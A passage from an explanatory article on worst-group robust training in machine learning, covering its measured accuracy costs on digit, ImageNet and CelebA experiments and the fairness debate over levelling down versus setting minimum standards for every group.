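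The other trick, slack variables, is a softer version of ignoring up to K examples. The training program can subtract part of the loss on some examples, up to a fixed total. If three examples have losses of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 and the total allowance is 0.6, the best choice is to subtract 0.5 from the first and 0.1 from the second. Both then count as 0.4, the highest remaining loss, which is what the program minimises. This keeps all the data, but it can still reduce the loss counted for rare cases with correct labels.

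Neither trick fixes a group's noisy labels. If 30% of group A's labels are wrong, about 30% of the labels in a random subsample of the group will be wrong too.

### Measured costs

Levy and colleagues measured both sides of the trade-off using robust training without group labels. They compared it with average-loss training whose weight penalty was tuned for the hardest subgroup, which made the comparison fair.

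On the digits, a subgroup is one digit in one style, and the hardest was typically the typed 9. Robust training cut the loss on the worst subgroup by 17.5% to 27%, depending on the objective. Average accuracy did not visibly drop, and the average loss rose slightly. On ImageNet, the loss on the ten classes where the model did worst fell by 5.6% to 9%, and accuracy on them rose by about 4 points, but average accuracy fell by about 1 point and the average loss rose by up to 10%.

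ImageNet's test set has 50,000 images in 1,000 classes, so ten classes contain about 500 images. A 4-point gain on those ten classes adds about 20 correct answers, while a 1-point drop over the whole test set removes about 500. The accuracy figures do not show which of the other classes lost accuracy, or whether a few of them lost a lot.

The two datasets also differ in a way that is consistent with the theory. The digit classifier gets fewer than 100 of its 60,600 training examples wrong, so it can fit nearly all of them at once. The ImageNet classifier gets more than 100,000 wrong, so giving some classes more weight has to make it do worse on others.

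Levy and colleagues draw on earlier work for another likely explanation of the small accuracy gains on the digits. Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and training minimises the mean loss over the worst 10% of examples. If 3% of answers are wrong, this mean is 0.3, and the only way to lower it is to make fewer mistakes overall. Robust training without groups then has the same goal as maximising average accuracy. Training with named groups avoids this because a mistake in one group can count for more than a mistake in another.

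Even with named groups, training on the worst group's loss can add many more mistakes than it removes. In the CelebA experiment with early stopping, group DRO gained 63 points for blond men and lost 2.8 points on average. Blond men are less than 1% of the images, so everyone else's accuracy must have fallen by about 3.4 points. The model therefore made roughly six new mistakes on other people's photographs for every mistake it stopped making on blond men. A net increase in mistakes is not inevitable, since CTC-DRO usually lowered the average error too.

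### Whether the cost is worth paying

In areas such as healthcare, where the quality of service matters most, Martinez and colleagues argue for judging a system by how well it serves its worst-off group. They would let the majority's loss rise only when this helps that group.

Osama and colleagues object that worst-group training can overemphasise very improbable conditions. In the disease example, the worst-group model has a loss of 0.25 for any mix of patients, and it beats the average-loss model only if the rare group grows from 10% of patients to more than about 43%. If the mix stays the same, preferring the worst-group model means counting each unit of loss in the rare group about 6.7 times as heavily as one in the majority. Some people would accept that ratio for missed cancers, but few would for errors in classifying hair colour.

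In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) object instead to what they call levelling down, which means making better-served groups worse off without helping anyone. Many fairness methods require equal performance across groups, and levelling down is one way to achieve it. If a cancer test finds 90% of cases in one group and 60% in another, ignoring a third of the positive results in the first group makes the rates equal. They argue that this harms people arbitrarily, stigmatises the groups it is meant to help and fails the aims of equality law. But they accept that a loss of accuracy can be justified when it raises a disadvantaged group's rate of detection.

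*Fairness With Minimal Harm* (2019) explains why requiring equal losses across groups often leads to levelling down. When one group's labels are noisier, the lowest loss a model can reach is higher for that group, and the only way to equalize the losses is to predict worse than necessary for the other group. Martinez and colleagues prove that a model with equal losses is never better for any group than their solution. For policymakers who still want equality, they suggest starting from that solution and raising the loss of the better-served groups.

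Worst-group training minimizes the highest group loss, not the gap between groups, so making a better-off group worse does not improve the objective. A majority group can still get worse, as in the example with losses of 0.6 and 0.1, because the objective ignores any loss below the highest. Anyone who uses the method should therefore compare every group's loss, not just the worst group's, with the result of average-loss training.

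Mittelstadt and colleagues prefer to "level up" by setting a minimum standard for every group, such as finding at least 80% of cancers. Once every group meets it, training can go back to improving average performance, which limits what the majority gives up. The standard can apply directly to the harm that matters, whereas, as *Resource-constrained Fairness* points out, minimax fairness treats low accuracy or high loss as the only harm. A group that no model can fit is again a problem, because if it cannot reach 80%, someone has to decide how far to lower the standard.

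All of these approaches compare groups, not people. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) notes that an earlier defence of helping the worst-off group did not explain why groups are the right unit. Suppose everyone in one group has a loss of 0.4, while in another group half have 0.6 and half have zero. The first group has the higher mean loss, 0.4 against 0.3, but the people with the highest losses are all in the second. Worst-group training would help the first group, possibly at the expense of the people with a loss of 0.6.
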